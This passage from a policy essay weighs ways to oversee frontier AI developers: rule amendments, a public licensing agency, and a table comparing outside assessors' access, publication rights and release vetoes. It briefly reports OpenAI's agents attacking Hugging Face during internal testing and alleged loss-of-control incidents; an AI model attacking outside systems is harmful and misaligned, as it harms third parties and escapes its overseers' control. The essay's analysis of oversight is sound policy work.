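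A narrower safeguard would judge each model by the rules in force when its assessment began, and apply amendments only to later models. This is simpler than barring a developer from amending a rule while it is deciding on a release under that rule, which would soon become unworkable. Under such a ban, a developer that releases a model every 60 days and assesses each one for 30 could amend its rules only half the time, and one whose assessments took 60 days could never amend them. A developer could still amend a rule the day before starting an assessment, so the safeguard works best with a delay before amendments take effect.

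Missing rules are harder to deal with. For example, OpenAI had not yet written its standard for Critical safeguards when Astra needed it. A ban on writing rules during the decision would have kept Astra on hold indefinitely. An outside body could have approved that one standard without taking over the rest of the framework.

### Requiring a public licence

Licensing would separate drafting from approval most completely. A public agency would set the standard, or approve a developer's draft, and nobody could release a covered model without the agency's permission. At present, American authorities mostly act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four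 firms*. No court has tested those allegations yet.

An agency that counted everyone's losses would have required the month's wait in the earlier example. The wait cost the developer $100 million, so if it had prevented only $50 million of harm, the agency should have allowed the release. But officials usually get more blame for an accident than for a delay, so they might have held the release back anyway. Deadlines would limit such delays, as would staged licences that let a developer serve a small group of customers while the agency finished its review.

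The licensing agency would need the same scarce experts as a pool would, and would compete with the developers' salaries to hire them. If it fell behind, it would have to reject models it couldn't assess or trust the developers' own summaries. Its staff might also hope for jobs in the industry, and companies would lobby over its standards. Licensing doesn't remove any of these problems, but it puts them in a public body whose decisions courts and legislators can examine. It also gives developers a reason to help the agency understand their models, because they need its permission.

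A licence for releases would not have covered the summer's worst known incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before any release decision. Apollo Research makes the same criticism of testing only finished models. To cover such cases, the agency would have to license large training runs or internal use, and inspect work that developers regard as their most valuable secret. A board's power over launches has the same gap, which is one reason embedded assessors are useful even without a veto.

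### Answers to the six questions

The last two rows describe possible designs. "Unclear" means that the terms described publicly don't settle the point.

| Check | Who appoints | Who pays | What it may see | Whom it may talk to | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI | Two reports, without confidential details | No |
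| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Approved researchers | Results on released models only, without confidential details | No, but its full findings go to a committee that can delay one |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | One large training run | Unclear | Unclear | No |
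| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Internal workings of models in training | The researchers it helps | Some findings as work proceeds | No |
| METR's study at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Extensive internal data, but not unrestricted access | About 15 employees interviewed | Its main conclusions, without most of the best evidence | No |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Unclear | Unclear in general; METR saw a private version of the report | Unclear | Unclear in general; METR published with redactions | No, unless the Trust's consent is needed and it waits for the review |
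| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Part of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Unclear | Leadership's decisions and Transluce's full findings | Unclear | Unclear | It can delay one |
| Reviewers from a common pool | An independent body | All large developers, through fixed contributions | Whatever the pool's rules guarantee | Any employee, if the rules say so | Findings, with redactions that the developer doesn't control | Only if a law or the developer's board adds that power |
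| Public licensing agency | The government | Taxpayers or licence fees | Whatever the law requires | Any employee, if the law says so | Its decisions and reasons, without trade secrets | Yes, by refusing permission |
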